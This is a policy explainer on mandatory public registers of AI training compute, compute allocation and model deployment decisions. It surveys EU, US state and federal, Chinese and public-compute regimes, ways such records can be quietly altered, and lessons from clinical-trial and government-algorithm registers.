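# Mandatory public registers of AI compute allocation and deployment decisions, and how to protect them from quiet alteration

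## What is a public register of AI compute and deployment decisions, and how can one be quietly altered?

A public register of AI compute and deployment decisions is an official list, open to anyone, that shows how much computing power the leading AI developers use, what they use it for, and which models they or a government decide to release. The law requires a filer, usually a company and sometimes an agency, to supply the entries, and a registrar to receive, publish and keep them. No country appears to run a complete register, though partial versions exist. Quiet alteration means changing a public record, removing it or letting it go stale without leaving a visible trace or giving a reason. US officials did this in 2026 when they took down or stopped adding to some of the nearest public equivalents to such a register.

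### What would go on record

Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. US state laws set the threshold for a "frontier" model at 10^26 FLOP. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months.

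People want this number on record mainly because it is available early. A developer knows how many chips it has booked, and for how long, before it has a model to test. That lets California's frontier AI law cover developers who have only begun a training run of that size, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026).

Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what people care about. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, settled for compute, model size and the amount of training data because they judged capability tests too immature to decide which models belong on a list. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". Compute will also become a worse stand-in over time. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026),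 a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that better algorithms may let models trained on less compute match today's frontier, so the regulator would have to keep revising the threshold.

Compute allocation is how a company, or a public programme that hands out computing time, divides its computing power among projects. The same chips can train the next model, answer customers' queries, run safety tests, or run AI systems that do AI research with little human help. This last use made allocation a subject of debate in 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes "pacing", meaning that if automated research crosses a danger threshold, policy should push developers to move compute and staff from that research to serving users or making the research safer. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had done this unless its compute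 allocation was recorded somewhere.

A deployment decision is a decision to release, restrict, withhold or withdraw a model, or to use it extensively inside the company. Internal use counts because it comes before public release and can last a while. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber-attack capabilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it, as Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*.

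Governments make deployment decisions too. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, lists a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under a US export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both during a period when the government worked without published criteria. A register entry for the shutdown that read "Commerce Department, export control" would be accurate but might explain little. The Commerce Department formally blocked the models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

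The argument for recording these decisions is that they affect people who had no part in making them. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that executives with a legal duty only to their shareholders should not alone decide how fast a model is rolled out or which tests are done first.

### Register, company disclosure, confidential report

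Much of the discussion of AI "registries" is about files the public would never see, so it helps to ask who holds the master copy and who can read it.

In a public register, an official registrar holds the record and anyone can read it. A company's own disclosure may also be compulsory and public, but it sits on the company's website, where the company can edit it. The usual example is a system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. A confidential report goes only to a government, so the public has no earlier version to compare and cannot notice if someone changes it.

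ARI's blueprint combines all of these. Developers would file their safety frameworks (their written plans for handling severe risks) with a federal regulator, which would publish them all in a catalog. Developers would publish system cards themselves. They would also send the government confidential quarterly filings on how far they have automated their own research, including the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. That share is the blueprint's main figure on compute allocation, and the public would not see it. The public would get summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight, and an annual aggregate report.

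The same document can be held by different parties under different laws. From 2027, New York will require large developers to register through a state portal but publish their safety frameworks on their own websites, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The company will therefore hold the published text, whereas ARI would have the regulator hold it. Who should hold disclosures about internal deployments is also an open choice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and Mehta, 2026) proposes one set of disclosures for both public system cards and private reports to regulators.

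### From a national registry to the 2026 debate

Governments were listing algorithms before anyone proposed a registry of frontier models. McKernon and colleagues trace the practice to a 2019 mayoral order in New York City covering the city's own algorithmic tools, and to China's 2021 national registry of algorithms that could sway public opinion. China later added a second track for large models, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

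In July 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed a confidential registry. Developers of models near or above the level of GPT-4 would tell a secure government office about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers who filed deceptively would face penalties including de-registration, which would shut them out of the market because using an unregistered model would be illegal. The draft EU AI Act of the time would have put model details in a public database, but Hadfield and colleagues argued that some commercial details deserve protection.

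Later in 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that no existing model had reached that threshold. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the largest training runs do reach it, but by then the order was no longer in force. McKernon and colleagues' proposal turned the 2023 registry idea into a list of fields, including compute for training, retraining and post-training. They too wanted the result "pragmatically confidential", because they worried that disclosure could expose trade secrets, give careless developers training techniques to copy, and feed a race. Hadfield also co-wrote this report, with Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators, so the two proposals are less independent than they look.

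In a Canadian parliamentary committee record on openparliament.ca, a member recalled witnesses who favoured a federal registry of general-purpose generative models, with risk evaluations and mitigation plans. The member believed the witness then speaking found the idea too complex.

In 2025 the emphasis moved from informing the government to informing the public. The California report, which Cuéllar co-led, argued under the motto "trust but verify" that transparency starts with requiring industry to publish information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), which Cuéllar also co-wrote, looks at how California is implementing the law that followed the report.

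By then the US government was also withholding information. An executive order of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The White House finalized the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who may read it. The group Protect Democracy has gone to court to enforce an information request for the framework, as Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains.

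Several proposals now compete to fill the gap:

- A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.
- ARI's framework would give Washington a closer view of how developers use AI to build new models, as DiMolfetta reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).
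- Anthropic's draft bill would have developers publish safety plans and model reports while incident reports go to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only Commerce could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* recounts. A court order would ordinarily leave a better record than informal pressure does.

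As reported, none of these would create a public list of who uses how much compute for what.

### Eight ways a record can mislead

The examples below are hypothetical unless the text after the table says otherwise. "Minister" means any political superior who can instruct the registrar or rewrite its rules.

| What happens | Example | Who could do it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A department takes down the page that names the companies handing over models for tests. | Registrar, minister, intruder | A dead link, and any copies elsewhere |
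| Overwriting | A training-compute figure drops from 8 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 under the same date. | Registrar, intruder, or a filer with editing rights | None on the page; an earlier copy exposes it |
| Backdating | A company records a release decision in May and dates it March, before an accident in April. | Filer or registrar | Internal server records, or an outsider's April copy that lacks the entry |
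| Never filing | A developer trains a model above the threshold and tells nobody. | Filer | None in the register; perhaps the model itself, once released |
| Ceasing to update | Quarterly figures appear until June and then stop. | Filer, registrar, minister | A gap, for readers who know when the next entry was due |
| Narrowing the fields | A new form drops the question about compute for automated research. | Minister, or a registrar with rule-making power | The old form; the new entries look complete |
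| Unpublished annex | "See confidential supplement" replaces a number. | Filer with the registrar's consent, or minister | The cross-reference, as long as it stays in |
| Split view | The website shows foreign readers an older version than domestic readers get. | Registrar, or an intruder who controls the server | None until two readers compare |

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* covered the news that day. By 11 May the announcement's page was gone. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* carried a Reuters check that found an error message at the address and later a redirect to CAISI's own site. Spokespeople did not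 immediately respond, and in July Transformer still described the removal as unexplained. The redirect is harder to notice than the error message, because someone who follows an old link to a working government page may not realise that anything is missing. Reporters had already written up this press announcement, but a compute figure in a register would have had far fewer readers and perhaps no newspaper copy.

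A publisher can quietly alter a register without deleting anything, by no longer updating it. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays a claim from another outlet's unnamed sources that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Transformer states the same thing as fact. The older reports could all stay online and be accurate while readers assume that nothing newer exists. There was also no obvious missed deadline because, as Transformer points out, no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities.

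A political superior can alter a register without a password by telling the registrar to take an entry down. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April, after four days in the job. By November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A registrar in that position would find it hard to refuse such an instruction.

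Narrowing the fields is harder to spot because the change is made in the reporting rules. ARI's blueprint guards against the removal of whole disclosure categories by writing them into statute, but it leaves subcategories and measurement rules to the regulator. An agency could keep "share of compute devoted to autonomous work" on the form but define "autonomous" more narrowly, and every filing would still look complete.

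If a developer never files an entry, comparing old and new copies of the register will not reveal the omission. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, therefore treats checking declared training compute as a separate task from checking for undeclared training runs. Rules can also make a lack of filings look normal. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and maintain entries only for the most capable ones, which saves paperwork but means that an entry left unchanged for two years may be lawful.

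### False when filed, or changed afterwards

The entry that gives 2 × 10^26 operations for a model that really took 8 × 10^26 could be wrong for two reasons. The developer may have filed the low number, and the registrar then preserved the error by keeping the entry faithfully. Or the developer may have filed the right number and somebody changed it a year later, in which case an audit of the developer will find accurate records and miss the problem.

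Guarding against false filings requires someone who can inspect the developer's own records, and a penalty. Hadfield and colleagues propose removing deceptive filers from the register, McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of turnover, and ARI proposes penalties for knowingly false statements and failure to keep records. These sanctions all target the filer, but the registrar or the minister above it may also change an entry later. Guarding against that requires copies outside their control and a visible history of each entry. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes something similar for a legal registry of AI agents and data, in which a tamper-evident chain would record the registration and each change of status. Such a chain does not protect against a false filing, because it would preserve the false information as submitted.

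McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or update their entries twice a year, and ARI would protect a developer that finds and fixes its own errors in good faith. These rules are sensible, and under them honest entries will change fairly often. If the register shows only the current value, readers cannot see that an entry has changed, let alone whether the change was an honest correction or a falsification.

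## What do existing laws and programmes already put on public record?

No government appears to publish how much compute a named company used to train a named model. Governments do publish, or soon will, some related facts: which AI applications are on sale in Europe, which companies count as large frontier developers in New York, which chatbots have filed with the Chinese authorities, and how much computing time a public programme has given away. A few of these lists reveal more about compute than their contents suggest.

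### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act provides for something close to a true register, a single database that the European Commission runs and anyone can search, but it covers applications of AI, not the large general models underneath them. Under Article 49, a provider (roughly, whoever puts a system on the market under its own name) must register itself and the system before releasing it if the system falls in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems.

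Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows gaps in the AI Act's public record. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Act does not cover purely military systems.

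Under Annex VIII of the EU AI Act, an ordinary entry gives the provider, the system's name and purpose, the countries where it is on sale, and whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. The market status is a limited record of deployment decisions, and no field covers compute.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended these rules in July 2026. It keeps the Article 49(2) duty to register systems that fall in a sensitive area but that their providers have concluded are not high-risk, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task. Recital 22 calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and the amendment deletes only two of the nine registration fields. Some summaries describe the duty as gone, probably because the Commission's original proposal would have dropped it.

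The two deleted fields were point 7, a short summary of why the provider thinks its system is not high-risk, and point 9, the list of countries where the system is on sale. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and declares it exempt. The public entry will still show which legal exemption the company relies on, but not why the company thinks it applies. The company must still write down its full assessment, and national authorities can ask for it, but a journalist or a rejected applicant can't check the reasoning. The rule for the closed law-enforcement section still requires point 9, even though that point no longer exists.

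The amendment does not change Section 5 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains the registration duty, so the duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 until 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk. Until those rules apply, providers probably have nothing to register, so December 2027 is the realistic start date. The Commission also describes the high-risk rules as postponed until December 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

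Even then the database will start with few entries, because high-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Existing systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

### The EU's missing list of large models

Under separate rules, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

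There is no sign of this list as of December 2026, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the first edition. Notifications are sent by email to an address given in the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission did not name the recipients when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal questions about model safety in August. A Commission vice-president reportedly confirmed only that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The Commission is able to publish a list, since it named more than 180 organisations that had signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content as enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times.

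Article 52(6) doesn't require the missing list to include compute figures, so a list of model names alone would satisfy it. Readers could usually infer that a listed model took more than 10^25 operations to train, but the Commission can also designate models on other criteria. A model above that threshold could also be left off the list, since its provider can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, and if it raises it, models could drop off the list even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

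Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must record the computing resources they used for training in technical documentation, and must give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission may prescribe how to measure these resources so that the documentation is comparable. But the Act's confidentiality rules cover this documentation, so the public cannot obtain the figure that a compute register would contain.

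The public does get a summary of the content each provider used for training, which the provider publishes itself. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin tried to count these summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 in early August and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. Later that month, the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published theirs. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August.

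The two counts aren't comparable because one covers models and the other covers companies. A more basic problem is that outsiders have no official list of the models that require a summary, so AIAL had to work out which summaries were missing. A register would solve this problem even if its entries contained little of interest.

### California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish documents on their own websites rather than in a public register. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must post a safety framework, and any developer that releases a frontier model must post a transparency report with it. Reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are not public. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 with similar requirements,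 plus independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers.

New York adopted much of California's approach and added an official list. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The state opened its filing portal in November 2026. A new office in the state's financial regulator, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust), keeps the list.

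Section 1428 of the General Business Law, which the New York State Senate publishes online as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), sets out what the statement must contain. A filer gives its names, addresses, significant owners and three contact persons. A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of five percent or more, or has held one in the past five years, while a listed company need only name owners of fifty percent or more. Filers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes. The statute does not require them to report their compute or which models they have, though the office may ask for more information.

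The office must then "maintain and publish a list" of the developers that have filed. The statute excludes the contact details from publication and does not address the rest of the filing. The office could therefore publish the ownership information too, but a list of names would be enough to comply.

Even a list of the companies that have to file reveals something about their compute. The bill that rewrote the law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year and has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company on the list has in effect told the state that it has at least started a run of that size. The list doesn't distinguish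 a company that has just passed the compute threshold from one at fifty times the threshold, and it may stay the same for years while the companies' compute grows.

The law puts a deployment decision on record only when the developer releases the model. When it deploys a new or substantially modified model, a developer must publish a report with the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a developer need not publish a report on a model that it shelves or keeps for its own staff. If the New York law had applied while Anthropic was using Mythos Preview only internally, the only record would have been in a quarterly summary of internal risks. Those summaries go to the state in confidence, and the bill exempts them from New York's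 public-records law.

From 2028 the office will also write an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but the law only requires it to send the report to the governor and legislative leaders. The law exempts universities doing academic research, and also the Empire AI consortium, New York's publicly backed computing programme.

### Washington: one order revoked, one unpublished, one bill

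The US government once required reports on compute. President Biden's order of October 2023 covered large training runs and also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to tell the Commerce Department its location and computing power. With chips that do 10^15 operations a second, that means a cluster of about 100,000 chips. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. The revocation ended the only federal duty to report compute, but it took nothing off the public record because the reports were never meant to be public.

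Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary review, but the White House decided not to publish the review's framework. The review could produce a good record of deployment decisions, with a date and an outcome for each model. If officials keep one, they have not published it.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a federal public list like New York's. Large frontier developers would file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department each year, and an under secretary would publish the list of filers. The statement would contain almost exactly the same information as New York's. The bill's transparency reports would also be similar, but machine-readable. Registration would start a year after enactment. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

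The federal bill uses a different entry test. It counts a developer as large if, over the past three years, the developer and its affiliates earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A lab that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion over that period would be on the federal list but not on New York's. A lab that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would be on neither, even if it had trained a model with far more than 10^26 operations. It would have to publish a transparency report when it released a model. If it had no plans to release one, it would not have to publish anything or send the government quarterly reports on internal use. This gap is strange because outsiders are least able to guess how a company with huge compute and no customers uses that compute.

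The bill goes a little further than New York on deployment decisions. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment, and gives releasing a model's weights as an example. A developer that first sold access to a model and later let anyone download it would therefore have to publish a second report. If a deployment is confidential for security reasons, the developer would give its report to the government and could withhold the public version until an ordinary release.

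### China's list of filed services

China has published the most register entries about generative AI. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The regulator has published lists of filed services since April 2024 and had counted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

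An entry gives the model's name, the company, the province and the date of filing. Companies must file before they can offer a service, so the date shows roughly when they got permission to launch. This makes the list useful as a record of deployment decisions. It doesn't record compute, though, and it leaves out refusals and services that companies use only internally.

### Computing time that governments give away

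Only the programmes that allocate time on publicly funded computers put compute figures on public record with names attached. They do so because they award a scarce public good through competitions, and funders are used to announcing who won.

EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, publishes a list of the projects it awards computing time, with the machine, the period and the amount of time for each, usually in node-hours (a node is one server, often with several AI chips in it). In 2024 four European companies, Lingua Custodia, Multiverse Computing, Tilde and Unbabel, won a competition that gave them eight million hours between them to train language models. If each got two million chip-hours on chips doing 10^14 useful operations a second, that would be about 7 × 10^23 operations per company, less than a hundredth of the American frontier threshold.

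India's awards are larger. In April 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that subsidises access to chips, selected the start-up Sarvam AI to build a large language model for Indian languages and gave it 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the allocation could deliver at most around 6.5 × 10^25 operations. Real training runs get perhaps forty percent of that, or about 2.6 × 10^25. An outsider can therefore work out from a public announcement that this award alone could take a model past the EU's threshold but not the American one, while official records don't allow the same calculation for OpenAI or Anthropic.

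The American and British programmes are less informative. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers from agencies and companies, publishes the lead researcher, institution and machines for each project it awards. The UK's AI Research Resource is harder to follow because it awards time on the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers through separate calls, and there seems to be no single public table of how much time each recipient got.

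All of these are records of awards, so they don't show whether a team used less computing time than it received or bought more elsewhere. They also describe the proposed use of that time, which may differ from the actual use.

### The regimes side by side

The dates below are when each duty takes practical effect. "Implied" means a reader can infer only that a developer or model is above some threshold.

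| Regime | Compute figures | Allocation | Deployment decisions | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database (December 2027) | None | None | Whether a system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Open, apart from a closed section for policing and migration |
| EU list of systemic-risk models (duty since August 2025) | Implied, usually above 10^25 | None | None | No sign of the list by December 2026 |
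| EU technical documentation (since August 2025) | Training compute | None | None | Confidential |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | None beyond the threshold | None | Releases | Company websites |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027) | None known | None known | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus audits |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Implied, above 10^26 | None | Releases | State list of filers; reports on company websites |
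| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Implied, above 10^26 | None | Releases and major changes in how a model is deployed | Federal list of filers; reports on company websites |
| US order of 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Large training runs and cluster capacity | None | None | Confidential |
| US voluntary review (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Framework unpublished |
| China's filings (lists since 2024) | None | None | Date of filing for a public service | Open list |
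| EuroHPC | Hours awarded | Public machines only | None | Open |
| US research resource pilot | Machines awarded | Public and donated resources only | None | Open |
| UK AI Research Resource | Patchy | Public machines only | None | Patchy |
| IndiaAI Mission | Chips awarded | Subsidised chips only | None | Government announcements |

In the allocation column, no regime whose terms are public shows how a company divides the chips it owns or rents between training new models, serving customers and automating its own research. The public can find out how much computing time two private developers, Sarvam and Multiverse, were given, but those figures show how a government divided up its own chips or subsidies. The FRONTIER Act would not reveal companies' own allocations if it passed. The 2023 order didn't either, since a cluster report gave the size and location of a data centre but not what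 the company ran in it. Outsiders can't check whether the review under the 2026 order does, because its terms aren't public.

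## How have mandatory public registers fared in other fields?

No country has run a full register of AI compute, so researchers cannot study one directly. But governments have run public registers of clinical trials, factory pollution and companies for decades, and lists of their own algorithms for a few years. Researchers and auditors have counted what is missing from these records and sometimes checked whether the entries are true.

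### Clinical trials: missed deadlines and no fines

Companies and researchers are tempted to publish the trials that make a treatment look good and leave the rest unpublished. A US law of 2007 therefore requires the sponsors of certain drug and device trials (the companies, universities or agencies responsible for them) to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, an official public register. They must do so within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. Most of the 500,000-plus studies on the register fall outside the law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

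The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial whose results are late. Detailed rules came into force only in 2017, and the first results under them were due in January 2018.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register and used the official criteria to identify every trial with results due by September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all. The on-time share stopped improving in mid-2018. They estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion in fines, but found no public record of a fine or any other enforcement under the new reporting rules.

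Large, experienced sponsors were more likely to report on time. Companies had about three times the odds of universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and the sponsors with the most registered trials had about twelve times the odds of the smallest. Frontier AI developers look more like large drug companies, so the overall on-time rate of 40.9% is probably too low a forecast for them. US government agencies had the lowest rate, at 31.4%, which is a bad sign for any AI register that relies on agencies to record their own decisions to block or release a model.

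Once a company's trial was overdue, however, it was more likely than other sponsors' trials to stay unreported. Perhaps universities mostly miss deadlines because they are disorganised, while companies that miss them are more likely to have a reason for not reporting.

The most relevant evidence for a register with a few rich filers may come from a smaller study of trials behind FDA approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs, *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018). Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law and all 41 trials subject to it. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the industry may explain some of the increase. These sponsors also wanted the FDA to approve a drug, so they had a good reason to keep their paperwork in order. New York's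 AI law creates a similar incentive by making a current filing a condition of operating in the state.

Some trial sponsors have no legal duty to post results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of trials past the deadline in October 2020 had no results on the register. US law covered only four of these unreported trials. Results from some of the others may have appeared in journals, and universities report less than companies anyway. Still, the gap between these sponsors and those with a legal duty suggests that even an unenforced law gets more results posted than voluntary reporting does.

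### More reminders, still no fines

The FDA first sends a late sponsor a warning called a pre-notice, and can then send a formal notice of noncompliance. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, as of April 2026. In July, the fines column in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of formal notices was blank for all eight. The table lists a response letter for six of them, so a formal notice may get a result without a fine, but the FDA has sent very few.

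The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and start imposing fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion.

The FDA became somewhat more active in 2026. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It also reported that 29.6% of the studies "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results on the register (FDA, 2026). The figure in the 2019 data was 36.2%, so reporting may have improved a bit, but the FDA did not give the years its analysis covers, and the two counts may not include the same kinds of trial. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over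 lack of trial data*).

Outsiders have tried public pressure instead. DeVito and his colleagues set up a website that lists each overdue trial by sponsor, which Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science was still updating in November 2026 (*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*). UAEM used this data to press 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). The change was small, the period was short, and UAEM reported no comparison group, so the campaign may have had no effect.

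DeVito and colleagues conclude that filers miss deadlines when nobody punishes them for it. The clinical trial data can't strictly prove this, because the FDA has apparently never fined anyone for filing late.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the register, caused some of the gaps itself by reading the law as exempting certain trials from the decade before 2017. The journalist Charles Seife and Peter Lurie, who heads a consumer group, sued. In February 2020 a federal judge held in *Seife v. HHS* that the law "unambiguously" required results from those trials (CSPI, *Transparency advocates win victory for public access to clinical trial data*, 2020). But the ruling did not make anyone collect them. Wicks and Clissold (2020), in *Court Determines That Decades Worth of Missing Data Must Be Published*, noted that enforcement still depended on the FDA's discretion, and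 *The Lost Decade* (2021) warned that without enforcement the victory might be largely symbolic.

### What a trial's version history reveals

Sponsors can update an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov at any time, and they often should, because plans change. The register keeps the old versions public. This matters most for the primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether a trial succeeded, because a sponsor that can swap it after seeing the data has a good chance of finding something that improved.

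Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, reviewed the full history of 1,746 randomised trials that German university hospitals completed between 2009 and 2017. In 23% of them, the primary outcome on the register changed after the trial started. In 8% the change was major, meaning the sponsor added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one.

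The register was also compared with the published article for a random sample of 292 trials. Counting every stage, 55% of these trials had some change and 23% had a major one. In 14% of the sample, the article matched the latest register entry, and the change was visible only in older versions of the entry. Two of the 161 articles about trials with a change mentioned it.

Many of these changes are innocent. A "minor" change could be a clearer description of the same measurement. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when they compared entries with articles, partly because some articles did not make clear what the primary outcome was. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* tests language models as a way to find such changes. In its 150 trials, about a fifth of the outcomes that sponsors first registered were missing from the latest version, and only a tenth of the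 outcomes in the latest version were unchanged. Often the sponsor had just added detail, so someone still has to check which changes in a version history matter.

Changing a trial's start date can also hide late registration. Sponsors are supposed to register a trial before it starts. Suppose a trial starts on 1 April and the sponsor registers it on 1 June. If the sponsor later changes the start date to 10 June, the current entry makes it look as if the trial was registered nine days early. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* identified 235 trials whose start dates had changed in this way, two thirds of them after the trial had ended. Of the 113 resulting publications it checked, none mentioned the change, and 12 stated that the trial had been registered in advance. Some of the edits may be honest corrections, but without the edit history nobody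 would know to check.

A version history is less useful when a sponsor doesn't update an entry. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites work by Jones and colleagues, who found that some sponsors deliberately left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. An AI developer could similarly leave a finished training run marked "in progress" for a year.

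Entries from well-resourced filers are no less prone to discrepancies. In an exploratory analysis, Holst and colleagues found that the odds of a discrepancy were more than three times as high for industry-sponsored trials as for others. Drug companies file more punctually than universities and also seem to revise more, though some of those revisions may be diligent updates. Designers of a compute register should expect punctual filing and frequent revision from AI companies too, but the register would have few enough entries for a journalist to read every revision.

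### Governments' lists of their own algorithms

Registers of government algorithms are the closest in subject to an AI register, but public bodies file the entries and, in the three cases below, face no fine for leaving something out.

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments are meant to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The government made this mandatory for central departments in February 2024, by policy rather than statute. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since the standard became mandatory. Departments published a batch of records within weeks, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025. That looks low, given that the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and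 found 74 AI uses already in operation, although the two numbers don't measure the same thing because the standard exempts some tools and covers some that aren't AI.

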